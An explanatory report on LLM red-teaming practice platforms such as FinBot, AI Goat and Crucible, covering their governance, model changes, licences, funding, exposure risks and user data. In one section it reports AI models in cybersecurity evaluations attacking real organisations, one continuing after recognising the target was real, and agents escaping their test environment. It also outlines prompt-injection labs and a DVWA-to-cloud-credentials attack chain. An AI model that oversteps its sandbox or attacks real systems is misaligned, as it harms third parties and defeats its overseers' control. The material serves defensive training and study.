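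A founder's business can influence an alliance's priorities even if the alliance's rules are fair. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, recently launched the Blueprint Alliance with about a dozen companies to set standards for AI agents. Okta's executives deny that the alliance is a bid for dominance. But SC Media's *Okta* observes that all six of its guiding principles are about managing identities, and that it isn't clear how a data-security company could apply them. Identity matters for agents, as FinBot's file-deletion lab shows, but a founder with a different product might have chosen different principles.

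The governance rules of OWASP's GenAI project give sponsors no votes, which is a clear advantage over CoSAI. Employers can still gain influence, because people earn votes through sustained work, which is easier for those whose employers let them do it during office hours. The governance page doesn't limit how many voting members can work for the same company, though foundation-wide policies may address conflicts of interest. CoSAI does list each board member's employer. FinBot's volunteer page describes what its five leads do but not where they work.

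Open licences limit the power of these groups. If OWASP filled FinBot with advertisements for a sponsor's guardrail, other people could copy the code and remove the advertisements. They would still have to find maintainers and persuade learners to switch, and the original would keep the OWASP name.

Learners and instructors can test a platform's independence by checking whether its exercises work without a particular vendor's product. FinBot does well because its defence lab works with any checking service the learner connects. In versions before 2.0, AI Goat's highest defence level depends on NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA isn't listed as an owner, so the developers probably just preferred this tool, but learners who practise there still get to know NVIDIA's defences better than any other vendor's.

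## What does it take to keep a platform working?

An exercise that attacks an LLM can stop working even if nobody changes its code. The designer creates the weakness by choosing a model and writing a prompt for it, but an outside company often controls the model. If that company replaces it with one that is less likely to reveal secrets, the exercise may become impossible. With a more compliant model, a beginner may get the flag with the first message. SQL injection exercises in DVWA don't have this problem, because a vulnerable page stays vulnerable until somebody edits it.

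### Ten challenges that changed on one day

Dreadnode has published a dated record of model changes on Crucible, its hosted challenge site. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) lists the models behind 23 of the challenges. On 25 March 2025, ten of these switched from Mixtral 8x7B to Llama 3.3 70B. Nine had run on Mixtral for six months and the tenth for nearly five. The challenges kept their names, so someone who solved one in April had beaten a different model from someone who solved it in February.

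The paper explains that Dreadnode changed models when providers retired them or when new capabilities became available, but doesn't specify which reason applied that day. The study's data end four days before the switch, so they can't show whether the challenges became easier or harder. The designs of the challenges give some clues:

- In popcorn, a chatbot with access to a database must not reveal a table called "concessions". One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, with a request that misspelled the name as "confessions". The model replied that it couldn't permit the request, then printed the table anyway, flag included. That was Mixtral's mistake, and Llama may not make it.
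- In the squeeze series, a limit on tokens stops the model from printing the whole flag. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same limit can let out more or less of the flag.
- In the puppeteer series, the player has to make the model produce a particular phrase almost exactly. A model that follows instructions better could make this easier.
- In the brig series, an agent has to run system commands for the attacker. A more capable model might be better at refusing, but it might also be better at getting the commands right.

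Other challenges changed models sooner. One, called probe, moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini two days after it started. Ten challenges stayed on GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout, but their target may still have changed, because the record gives only the model's general name and OpenAI can change which version that name refers to.

### What the remedies cost

Maintainers can pin the model, which means fixing the exact version so that every learner attacks the same one. Pinning is most reliable with a downloadable model, like the one in dhammon's AI Goat. But an exercise with a pinned model resembles current products less each year.

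If the model has to change, maintainers can rewrite the prompts to restore the weakness. AI Goat keeps its system prompts in a separate folder, so rewriting them doesn't require changes to the server code. The documentation takes more work, because a maintainer who changes a prompt also has to check the example attacks, the published solutions and the results learners should expect at each level of defence. The new prompt may also change the difficulty, which would make old and new scores hard to compare.

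Automated solve tests can find broken exercises before learners do. Whenever the model or the prompt changes, a program sends each lab's known solution to the target many times, because even a good solution sometimes fails. Suppose a solution used to work 80% of the time and a new model cuts that to 50%. If the program tries it 20 times and raises an alarm when it works fewer than 12 times, it would catch the drop about 75% of the time. When nothing has changed, it would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. If all 46 labs in AI Goat 2.0 had solutions that normally worked 80% of the time, about 37% of full test runs would produce at least one false alarm for somebody to investigate.

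The tests also take time. Trying one message 20 times in each of 46 labs at three levels of defence produces 2,760 replies. At the speeds Mohammad gives for earlier versions, generating them would take roughly 8 to 23 hours on a machine without a graphics processor, or 46 minutes to 2.3 hours with one. Attacks that need several messages would take longer.

Solve tests don't show when an exercise has become trivial, because the known solution still works. To detect this, the program also has to ask for the secret outright and check that the model refuses. Level 0 of AI Goat would need an exception, since a blunt request is supposed to work there.

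Dreadnode, which operates Crucible, can more easily notice when a model change breaks a challenge because the site records every message, the reply and whether the attack succeeded. It could replay old successful attacks against a new model before switching to it, or watch for a sudden change in the solve rate afterwards. AI Goat's records stay on the learner's computer, so its maintainers may not find out that a lab has broken until somebody complains.

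Another remedy is to support several models in each lab. Learners can then continue if one model becomes unavailable, and they can see that an attack on one model may fail on another. But each extra model needs its own solve tests, and an instructor can compare scores only if everyone uses the same model.

Exercises are easier to maintain when the flaw is in the ordinary software rather than in the model. FinBot's missing check on who owns a file, for example, doesn't depend on the model. The model still has to call the delete tool, but most models that can use tools should do so when the request looks routine.

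### Which bugs should maintainers fix?

Most developers would treat a chatbot that leaks customer data as an emergency. AI Goat's maintainers ask people not to report it. Mohammad divides the project's flaws into two groups:

- **Intended, so not to be reported:** prompt injection, system prompt extraction, RAG poisoning, data leakage, weak default passwords, and scripts in the chatbot's replies that run in the browser at level 0.
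- **Unintended, so to be reported:** login bypass, arbitrary code execution, container escape, SQL injection and path traversal (reading files outside the permitted folder).

The intended flaws mostly harm an imaginary shop, while several unintended ones could harm the learner. A container escape, for example, lets an attacker out of the Docker container and into the computer it runs on. The type of flaw doesn't determine whether it is a bug, though. SQL injection is a standard exercise in WebGoat and DVWA but a bug in AI Goat, which doesn't set out to teach it. Logging in as the administrator with the published password is acceptable, but getting in without a password is a bug.

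Whether a flaw counts as a bug can also depend on the level of defence. A script that runs in a reply is part of a lab at level 0, but it is presumably a bug at level 1, which is supposed to remove HTML from replies. Prompt injection is intended at every level, even when a message gets past the guardrails at level 2. AI Goat's highest-scoring challenge, the 500-point Guardrail Erosion, seems to depend on gaps in the guardrails, so nobody could complete it if the maintainers closed them all.

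These rules predate the agent labs in version 2.0 and may be harder to apply to them. The rules list arbitrary code execution as a bug to report, but 12 of the new labs follow OWASP's list for agents, which includes unexpected code execution as a risk to learn about. If a lab teaches it, people will need to know how far the attacker's code is meant to reach. A rule to report anything that gets out of the lab's container would be clearer than a list of flaw types.

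Maintainers also get reports that a planted flaw doesn't work. In an LLM lab, the cause may be chance or a setup mistake, so a useful report has to include the exact model, the level of defence and how many times the attack failed in a new chat. Without these details, a maintainer could run the same attack, see it succeed and wrongly close the report.

### What neglect looks like

dhammon last changed his AI Goat on 22 August 2024, 13 months after creating it, according to the record that Ecosyste.ms copied from GitHub in March 2025. He may have resumed work since then. The record shows two open issues and 35 forks, which are copies that other people can develop separately. It also names seven lists of resources that include the project, and people kept bookmarking it, with its stars rising from 275 to 299 by February 2026.

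Because the model is pinned, the exercises may still work exactly as they did in 2023. However, the installer downloads the model from Hugging Face, a prebuilt image from Docker Hub and some libraries from Python's package index. If one of these becomes unavailable or incompatible, a newcomer may not be able to install the project even though its own code hasn't changed.

The teaching material has aged more visibly, because dhammon labelled the challenges using the numbering from a 2023 draft of OWASP's list. The second challenge, on insecure output handling, is labelled LLM02, which in the current list means sensitive information disclosure, so a player who looks it up there will read about the wrong risk.

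A long gap between changes doesn't prove neglect, because a project with two challenges may be finished. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) offers a rough comparison by listing when ten open-source attack tools last changed. Six had changed within the previous week, and a company or government institute backs all six. The other four had last changed between two weeks and 11 months earlier. Paid staff probably explain part of the difference, but these are tools rather than practice targets, and ten is a small sample.

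### Who pays?

Volunteers do much of the work on these platforms, but the models cost money to run. On a local platform, learners provide the computing. Crucible is free to players, so Dreadnode has to pay for the models it gets from OpenAI, Groq and Together AI. A few players can account for much of the cost. Mulla and colleagues report that one person sent 37,698 of the 214,271 attempts in their data. Limiting attempts would control the cost but make it harder for learners to measure how often an attack works. An agent platform probably costs more per attempt than a chatbot, because one FinBot invoice can pass through several agents that each call a model.

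The OWASP GenAI Security Project requires each proposal for a new initiative to identify enough contributors to meet its roadmap. Proposals can also request money for things like testing infrastructure.

In February 2023, a group of OWASP project leaders published an open letter to the foundation's board calling for better funding and support for projects. That August, ZAP, a widely used web security scanner, left OWASP for a project under the Linux Foundation. A platform that moves like this can keep its maintainers and code, but it loses OWASP's name and has to find a new source of support.

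Paid courses can fund a platform while its software stays free. DEF CON's *Attacking & Defending AI Systems, MCP, RAG, AI Agents through AIGoat* advertises a course in Bahrain on 8 and 9 November 2026, taught by AI Goat's two creators. A place costs 1,200 Bahraini dinars, or about $3,200, and the course is open only to government bodies and people from the Gulf Cooperation Council countries. Students use labs in the cloud, so the organisers provide the computing that free users must supply themselves. Twenty students would bring in about $64,000 before expenses and any share for DEF CON.

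A course gives the creators a reason to maintain the labs and a deadline for doing so. Version 2.0 came out the month before this course and covers many of the same topics, including MCP and the Agentic Kill Chain. The course may be one reason a project with two owners could add so much. Nalinikanth M also works as head of security for AI products at Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, so he presumably has limited time for free users. The creators could eventually keep their best exercises for paying students, although DEF CON promises these students a lab they can copy and take home.

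### What the licences allow

AI Goat's split licence helps its owners protect that income. The table compares it with other licences for similar material.

| Material | Licence | Can a company sell a course based on it? | What happens to modified versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of AI Goat's application code | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Others can release them under different terms if they keep the required notices |
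| AI Goat's prompts, labs, challenges and guides | Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Only with permission | Anyone who shares them must use the same licence |
| Written material from OWASP's GenAI project | Creative Commons BY-SA 4.0 by default | Yes | Anyone who shares them must use the same or a compatible licence |
| dhammon's AI Goat | GPL 2.0 | Yes | Anyone who distributes them must provide the source code under the same licence |

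A company that took only the Apache-licensed part of AI Goat would get a working shop and the guardrail settings, but no system prompts, lab definitions or challenges. It would have to write these before it could teach anything. The non-commercial part also includes the code for the nine evaluators and the flag generator. An open-source licence, as usually defined, must allow commercial use, so AI Goat as a whole isn't open source, although its README calls it that.

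Trainers can easily miss the restriction. The comparison with other platforms on AI Goat's website describes the project as "Completely free, Apache 2.0 licensed" and doesn't mention the second licence. It is also unclear how the restriction applies to a company that trains its own staff. The README suggests AI Goat for workshops and security teams, so the owners seem to welcome this, but a cautious company would get the owners' written permission.

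The restriction can affect the owners too. If an outsider contributes a lab only under the non-commercial licence, the owners need that person's permission to use it in a paid course. Many projects avoid this by asking contributors to grant extra rights. AI Goat had only four contributors in May 2026, so its owners could also ask each of them for permission.

OWASP makes a different trade-off by using a share-alike licence as its default. A security company can sell a course based on OWASP's guides, but if it publishes a modified guide, others can copy and sell that version too. OWASP's material is therefore used more widely, but OWASP has no guarantee of payment from those who profit from it. For software, the GenAI project prefers permissive licences such as Apache, which don't require companies to share their changes. AI Goat can't simply add OWASP's written material to its guides, because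 adapted OWASP passages must remain available for commercial use, which AI Goat's non-commercial licence forbids.

The owners separately claim the name as a trademark. Mohammad requires written permission to use "AI Goat" for a product or service, but allows non-commercial mentions in papers, blog posts and conference talks. The README describes the trademark as registered but gives no number or country, and the website uses the ™ sign, which doesn't require registration. The owners would probably find it hard to stop the two older projects from using the name. A new fork of the consortium's code is more vulnerable to a trademark claim, because the Apache licence gives it no general right to the name.

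### When another company buys the owner

Several companies that make red teaming products agreed to be acquired in 2026, including Promptfoo and Crucible's owner, Dreadnode. Promptfoo makes an open-source tool that tests LLM applications and attacks them automatically. In March, OpenAI announced in *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo* (2026) that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the tool open source and to continue supporting models from many providers.

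Eight months later, they had kept the first promise. Agent Security Index describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and reports a new release in October 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. The free edition allows up to 10,000 probes a month. If each attempt counts as one probe, that would be enough to run the 2,760-attempt solve test described above three times a month.

Under the MIT licence, OpenAI can't take back code it has already released. It could still reserve new features for Frontier or give less attention to testing competitors' models. Others could then maintain a fork, but they would have to do the work of a company that had 23 employees when it agreed to the sale.

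Crucible's players have less protection. On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026), a large security company, announced in *CrowdStrike to Acquire Dreadnode* that it had signed a definitive agreement to buy Dreadnode, Crucible's owner. It didn't disclose the price, but Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026) gives about $95 million, citing the Wall Street Journal. The deal had not closed by 9 November. CrowdStrike expects to complete it in the quarter ending 31 January 2027, a date reported in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026).

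CrowdStrike's announcement covers automated testing for business customers and doesn't mention Crucible. Dreadnode's staff will join a CrowdStrike research lab, which could leave fewer people to replace retired models and repair challenges. CrowdStrike could also decide that a free site isn't worth the cost of inference, or restrict it to customers.

There are also reasons to keep Crucible open. A free challenge site can attract job applicants and future customers. It also collects attacks, and CrowdStrike plans to use Dreadnode's testing data to improve its own security models. It is unclear whether that data includes messages from Crucible, so players who don't want their attacks used this way should check the terms after the sale. Instructors who rely on Crucible would be wise to have a local target ready before the next course begins.

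## What happens when a vulnerable platform is not isolated?

If a vulnerable platform is on the open internet, strangers can follow published instructions to exploit its planted flaws and take over the machine. Pentera's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026) shows how often this happens to web training applications. Pentera sells security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about forgotten systems.

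Noam Yaffe, a researcher at the company, found Hackazon, a deliberately vulnerable web shop, in a client's production environment. He took over the server by uploading a file and gained administrator access to Amazon's cloud. He then began the study to look for more cases.

Yaffe chose ten widely used training applications, each with a known flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server. He made a fingerprint for each from details such as its browser icon, page titles and distinctive responses. Shodan and Censys, two services that scan the internet and index what they find, returned more than 10,000 possible matches. After he removed duplicates, decoys and dead links, 1,926 live applications remained on 1,626 servers.

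Yaffe tested only the 974 servers (nearly 60%) that ran on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. His script broke into servers and collected 109 sets of credentials, each for a different cloud identity. If each set came from a different server, about 11% of the 974 servers yielded credentials. The report describes telling affected organisations afterwards but doesn't mention asking permission first, so the break-ins are not a suitable exercise for learners.

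The report calls the 974 servers "enterprise-owned", which is doubtful. Anyone can rent a cloud server, and Yaffe says many results didn't indicate who owned the server, so some probably belonged to students or hobbyists. The study also can't show what share of all installations are exposed, because Shodan and Censys don't detect those on private networks.

### From a training exercise to a cloud account

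Pentera uses DVWA to illustrate the route an attacker takes:

1. The attacker finds the login page and enters the default username and password. These still worked on 334 of the 616 DVWA installations, or 54%.
2. As administrator, the attacker switches DVWA to its lowest security level.
3. The attacker uploads a script through the exercise on insecure file uploads. DVWA saves it in a public folder, so opening its address in a browser runs it.
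4. The script queries the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud server can look up its own settings. The service also supplies temporary credentials for any role the owner has given the server.
5. The attacker uses those credentials to act directly in the cloud account. Depending on the role, they may be able to read stored files, collect passwords, start new servers at the owner's expense or take over the whole account.

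DVWA's designers intended the weaknesses in the first three steps. The last two depend on how the owner set up the cloud, since a server with no role has no such credentials to steal. Owners can leave credentials exposed without choosing to, because Google gives a virtual machine a default identity unless they specify another.

Yaffe found exposed applications belonging to three technology companies. At Cloudflare and F5, Google's default identity gave him read access to storage. At Palo Alto Networks, he gained full control of an Amazon account, which the company said was an isolated training account with no sensitive data. If so, the isolation limited the damage, although an intruder could still have run up charges. Pentera says all three companies fixed the problem before it published the report.

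### How many had attackers already found?

Attackers had broken into some of these servers before Yaffe did, leaving files on around 20% of the 616 DVWA installations, or roughly 123. The most common program was XMRig, which mines the cryptocurrency Monero on the victim's processor, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed training apps are showing up in active cloud attacks*. On at least one server, attackers had used DVWA's file upload exercise to install a real backdoor. Another script removed rival attackers' malware and restored itself if deleted.

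Accounts of the study differ on what the 20% refers to. Help Net Security applies it to DVWA, as the original report does. SiliconANGLE's *Pentera Labs warns vulnerable demo apps are being actively exploited* (2026) applies it to all the exposed applications, which would mean about 385 compromised installations. The wider claim also appears in a Pentera press release (2026) and in Yaffe's own article for The Hacker News (2026).

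The original report supports only the DVWA figure. It gives no compromise rate for the other nine applications, and Yaffe didn't test the 652 servers outside the three big clouds. According to the press release, the compromises were also in environments run by Fortune 500 companies and leading security vendors. But in the report, Pentera says it can't confirm that attackers had left anything at the vendors it names. Those companies had closed off access before Yaffe reached that part of the research.

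### What an LLM lab adds

The study covered web training applications, not LLM labs, so its percentages don't apply to AI Goat or FinBot. But Juice Shop, one of the applications Pentera looked for, added LLM challenges four months after the report came out, which makes the distinction less clear.

A lab that uses a commercial model needs an API key, which identifies the account billed for each request. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. In a training lab, the key is often in the server's environment variables (settings that programs read when they start), which Yaffe's script also collected. An attacker could therefore steal the key even from a server with no cloud role.

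Strangers who can reach the lab's chatbot can use it as a free general-purpose model without stealing the key, if they get it to ignore its shop instructions. Instructors should therefore create a separate key for each course, set a low spending limit and cancel the key afterwards. Labs that run a local model have no key to lose, but an attacker can still use the processor.

Tools that run code can make a break-in easier. An attacker has to exploit a flaw to run code on DVWA's server, but in an agent lab, running code may be an ordinary feature, as with FinBot's SystemUtils, and the attacker may only have to persuade the agent to use it. Designers can avoid the danger by simulating the tool, so that it records the command and returns an invented result. This makes the lab somewhat less realistic, because learners can't see what the command would have done to a real system.

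Even a tool that only fetches web pages can be dangerous. On a laptop, the bot in dhammon's AI Goat that looks up page titles might reveal the name of the learner's router. On a cloud server, a similar bot that returned whole pages might fetch credentials from the metadata service, without the attacker having to upload a script. Cloud providers have added protections against the simplest of these requests, but not every server uses them.

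Agents with outbound network access can also harm people outside the lab. FinBot learners practise sending vendors' bank details to an outside address, which is harmless as long as the vendors are fictional. Strangers who gained control of a similar agent that had a working network tool could use it to attack other systems, and the traffic would appear to come from the lab's owner.

Pentera recommends restricting outbound connections from training environments. This would have hindered the attackers it found, whose script downloaded XMRig from GitHub and other tools from Dropbox. A lab that runs a local model, as earlier versions of AI Goat did, can block all outbound connections, while one that uses a commercial model can block all except those to the model provider.

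Bishop Fox's Otto Support poses a different risk because learners connect their own assistant to a vulnerable MCP server. The target is fictional, but the assistant may have access to real files and work accounts. If malicious text from the server manipulates the assistant, the assistant could affect those files and accounts. Learners should use a fresh assistant with no other tools connected, preferably in a virtual machine.

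### Local and hosted labs

Running a lab on a laptop usually keeps it out of Shodan's results but doesn't fully isolate it. Docker makes published ports available to other computers on the network unless the user restricts them to the same machine. Someone on the same conference Wi-Fi might then be able to open a learner's copy of AI Goat and log in with the administrator's password from the setup guide. Weak default passwords are an intended flaw in AI Goat, which is reasonable on a private laptop but risky on a cloud server.

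Written warnings aren't enough to keep vulnerable platforms off the internet. DVWA's README tells users not to put the software on an internet-facing server, and WebGoat's tells them to disconnect from the internet while they use it. Yaffe still found 616 copies of DVWA online. Some may have been deliberate public demonstrations, but over half had the default password. Developers could prevent many accidents by having the installer generate a random password and set the software to accept connections only from the same computer until the user changes that setting.

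A cloud server an instructor sets up for a class needs the most care, because students have to reach it over the internet and nobody may remember to delete it. The instructor can put it in a separate cloud account, give it no access role and require students to log in through a private network to reach the lab. Pentera also recommends an automatic expiry date, which would help even if the instructor forgot the other precautions.

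The operator of a hosted platform such as Crucible takes on most of this work. Learners don't have to run vulnerable software on their own computers, but the operator has to keep them from interfering with one another. On a hosted site, for example, the missing ownership check in FinBot's file-deletion lab must affect only the learner's own simulated company. Otherwise, a learner who completes the exercise correctly could delete another learner's work.

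### Checking that the isolation works

Even well-funded AI developers can be wrong about whether a test environment is isolated. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the environments, had left a connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were involved in the three incidents. The two organisations it had reached by the time of the disclosure hadn't noticed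 the intrusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, that the first review missed. One model kept attacking after it recognised that a target was real, so the open connection doesn't fully explain what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames motivated reasoning by the models as well as poor operational security. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, used a previously unknown flaw to escape from their test environment before they attacked Hugging Face.

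Human learners could make a similar mistake if an instructor tells them that everything they can reach is part of the exercise. Before a class, the instructor can try to reach an outside website, the metadata service and a neighbouring computer from inside the lab. All three attempts should fail unless the exercise needs that connection. The instructor should repeat the test whenever the network settings change. Designers can also give fictional companies web addresses ending in ".example", which nobody can register.

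### Do public exercises teach attackers?

A lab with published solutions can train criminals as well as defenders. FinBot's workshop guide, for instance, explains how to get a fraudulent invoice approved and how to make an agent send out bank details. Supporters of such labs usually reply that the techniques are already public and that defenders need practice.

Most of the techniques are public, but a lab also gives people practice in using them, with hints, immediate feedback and as many attempts as they like. Somebody who has only read about an attack hasn't yet learned to carry it out. If that practice makes defenders more skilled, it presumably does the same for criminals.

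A better argument for keeping the labs open is that criminals can practice illegally on live systems, so closing the labs would mostly hurt people who obey the law. Pentera's findings partly fit this argument. The intruders on the DVWA servers wanted processing power and access, and they got in using default passwords and well-known flaws. But we can infer little from this about more ambitious criminals, who might value a realistic rehearsal before attacking a company's payment agent.

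Whether a lab helps defenders more than attackers also depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws it teaches people to exploit. They can fully fix FinBot's file-deletion flaw but not prompt injection, so a lab that teaches only persuasive wording may help attackers for longer than it helps defenders. Labs are easier to justify when learners also have to repair the system and test the repair.

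Tools that work on other people's systems are harder to justify than labs. Along with its report, Pentera released SigInt, an open-source program that can create a fingerprint from an application's GitHub repository and search the internet for exposed copies. An instructor could use it to find a forgotten copy of AI Goat on the university's servers, but an attacker could also use it to find copies run by other people. SigInt's listed functions don't include breaking into the copies it finds, but a training application's published solutions may already explain how.

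## Who uses the platforms, and what do they do there?

Anyone can install AI Goat without registering, and Oakley and Modalavalasa told workshop participants that they could use FinBot without signing in. The projects' maintainers therefore can't know exactly how many people use the software or who they are. Most public information comes from event organisers, teachers and operators of hosted sites, who count different things.

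### Meetups and conference workshops

AI Goat's website lists four events in India between July 2025 and February 2026. The attendance figures are the project's own.

| Date | Event | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | SecConf, Hyderabad | "200+" and "300+" | Saw a presentation and live demonstration |
| September 2025 | Null Hyderabad, a community meetup | 150+ | Tried hands-on exercises |
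| November 2025 | OWASP Hyderabad, a local chapter meeting | 100+ | Saw a demonstration |
| February 2026 | SeaSides, Goa | 80+ | Took a full day of training |

The SecConf entry lists more than 200 security professionals in its description but more than 300 participants on the line below. The total for all four events is therefore at least 530 or at least 630, depending on which figure is used. The number of different people is probably lower, because three of the events were in the same city and some people may have attended more than one.

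These figures also include both people who carried out attacks and people who only watched. Only two entries describe hands-on practice, and those events had about 230 participants in total. Few attendees seem to have later helped build the software, since the project still had only four contributors in May 2026.

The FinBot workshop at the SANS summit on 21 April 2026 was more structured, with two 90-minute sessions and a 15-minute break. Oakley and Modalavalasa planned 120 minutes for the six labs, or 15 to 25 minutes each, and left the rest for slides, orientation, spare time and a wrap-up. That is enough time to follow a guide and see each attack work, but it leaves little time to try an idea, watch it fail and work out why, which is most of what a tester does on an unfamiliar system.

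Participants could request a certificate during the break, before they had started the last three labs, by giving a name, an email address and, optionally, their employer. The slides don't mention a test or a minimum score. The certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that someone attended the workshop, but not that they solved any of the labs.

### A university course

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course that Portland State University ran in spring and autumn 2024. The course mainly teaches students to use LLMs for security work, such as analysing malicious code or looking up threats. The third of its four parts covers attacking LLM applications.

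By then the students have built such applications. They start by comparing models, then use LangChain, a framework for building LLM software, to make a RAG system and several agents. One agent answers questions about a database and will delete the users table if asked. The students then work with a safer version, which can run only one fixed query and rejects usernames containing anything except letters and digits. They therefore see both the flaw and the fix in code they understand, which would be hard to do in a three-hour workshop.

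The course predates FinBot and the consortium's AI Goat, so the teachers had to combine PortSwigger's free hosted labs with attack exercises they wrote or adapted. In one of their own exercises, an agent looks up a Pokémon in a poisoned document that makes it run a command on the computer.

Feng and Baker-Robinson don't say how many students took the course or how well they did. The slides, lab exercises, code and recorded lectures are public and free to modify, so other teachers may have used them too.

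### Companies and people practising alone

Company training leaves much less of a public record. A security team could install AI Goat on its own machines and practise for months without the project's maintainers knowing. Commercial training companies such as SecureFlag presumably know how many developers start and finish their labs, but their customers may not want those figures published.

Xakep's April 2026 guide describes working alone from a practitioner's point of view. The writer wanted free tools that run on an ordinary computer and need no paid model subscription. Hardware matters more for people working alone because automated testing may require one model as the target and another as the attacker, and few people can run several at once. The recommended practice target, DVAIA, needs at least 8 GB of memory and preferably 16 GB. For complete beginners, the writer suggests PortSwigger's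 four LLM labs, which need no installation.

DVAIA's developers meant people to attack it by hand, but the guide's writer uses it to try out automated attack tools. In 2002, Hau proposed using WebMaven the same way. If a scanner misses a deliberately planted flaw, a tester has good reason not to rely on it for a client. The guide also covers Folly, which supplies tasks, such as extracting a secret, but no model. Learners connect the model they want to attack, and the writer considers an old version of Llama ideal.

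Practice in free local labs produces no attendance figure, certificate or score that anyone else can see. It may still be common, since the labs suit people who have no employer willing to pay for training and no meetup nearby.

### What people did on Crucible

Dreadnode has published an unusually detailed record of how people use its site, Crucible. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 LLM challenges from 16 February 2024 to 21 March 2025. Some users came through competitions that the security conference Black Hat and Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, held on Crucible in 2024.

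Most users practiced little. The median user tried two challenges and made 18 attempts. The mean was 128 attempts because a small group made thousands. One user made 37,698, about 18% of the total, and without that person the mean falls to about 106. A typical user's practice amounted to one or two conversations with a chatbot, perhaps less than a workshop participant does in an afternoon.

Users solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried, counting all the messages a person sent on one challenge as a single case. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded, so people often had to persist to solve a challenge. Nearly 700 users (41.1%) never solved any, and the rest solved more than three each on average.

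The extractor challenge, in which the player has to get protected information out of a model, may explain part of that failure rate. About half of all users tried it, and only a third of those users solved it. Anyone who started with extractor, failed and left would be among the 41.1%, even if they could have solved an easier challenge. That figure also includes people who gave up after two messages and people who kept trying all weekend.

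The number of attempts mostly shows where people got stuck. On the easiest challenge, pieceofcake, 28% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.03% on the hardest, brig1. Brig1 received 55,201 attempts, more than a quarter of the total, from 311 people, only 14 of whom solved it.

The paper is less clear about how long people practised. It gives a median of 22 minutes for solved challenges and 42 minutes for unsolved ones, but elsewhere reports much shorter solve times.

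Judging by their IP addresses, the largest groups of users were in Singapore (598), the United States (559) and Taiwan (110). Mulla and colleagues warn that particular events and targeted outreach affected these numbers, and the GovTech competition probably explains much of Singapore's lead. The figures therefore show where Dreadnode found players, which may be quite different from where most people interested in LLM red teaming live.

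### Did automation help?

Crucible users can type their attacks into a chat window or have programs send them automatically through a separate interface. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used some automation, compared with 47.6% of those they attempted only by hand. Mulla and colleagues present this difference as a significant advantage for automation, but it doesn't show that people who typed their attacks would have done better with a script.

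The main problem with comparing success rates is that users chose their own method. People who can write an attack script may already be more skilled, and those who write one have probably decided to keep trying. Easier challenges don't explain the overall gap in success rates, because automated efforts succeeded more often on 25 of the 30 challenges and people tended to automate the harder ones. However, many of these per-challenge comparisons depend on only a few automated efforts.

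Persistence also affected which efforts counted as automated. The researchers divided the record into sessions, which are runs of attempts on one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. They labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of 10 or fewer as manual. A statistical classifier and two LLMs helped label the less obvious cases. A visitor who sent three messages would therefore count as manual whether they gave up or succeeded on the third, so the rule doesn't always lower the manual group's success rate. The labels are also uncertain, since one of the LLMs found 580 automated sessions and the other 881.

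The two groups also made different numbers of attempts, averaging 472.5 for automated work and 8.0 for manual work, according to the paper. If every message had an independent 2% chance of success, eight attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 472 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one. A large gap could therefore appear even if the scripts' attacks were no better than the people's.

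These averages fit the data if they are per user-challenge pair, meaning one user's work on one challenge. There are 6,627 such pairs, 347 of which involved automation. Multiplying each group's average by its number of pairs and adding the results gives a total within 100 attempts of the actual one. The paper reports the averages per session, which can't be right. It counts 868 automated sessions, which at 472.5 attempts each would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the whole dataset.

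The paper's 5.2% figure for automation has a similar problem. The abstract applies it to users and the introduction applies it to attacks, but the counts fit user-challenge pairs (347 of 6,627). If the averages also describe pairs, those 347 pairs produced about 164,000 attempts, roughly three quarters of all attempts on Crucible.

Manual work looks better when measured by attempts. It took about 17 attempts per solved challenge, while work that used automation took about 680. This comparison is also unfair, because people used automation more on the hard challenges. But the number of attempts still matters if each one costs money or might alert a security team.

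More than half of the 347 pairs combined manual and automated sessions. Mulla and colleagues suggest that this combination may be best, with people finding a promising idea and programs testing variations of it. In their data, however, combined efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time and purely automated ones 76.9%. People may have turned to a script after getting stuck, which would put more of the difficult cases in the combined group.

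The authors worked for Dreadnode, which sells automated testing and so benefits from a result in favour of automation. This is a reason to seek independent confirmation rather than dismiss the finding. A fairer test would randomly assign people to work with or without a script and give both groups the same challenges and time. Its results would also include the number of attempts, since people use scripts partly to make more of them.

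### Prize competitions

Prize competitions record far more attempts per person. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest held in May and June 2023 that drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. Entrants had to make a model produce a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers held office hours on the chat server of Learn Prompting, a community with more than 20,000 members, so some entrants probably took part to learn.

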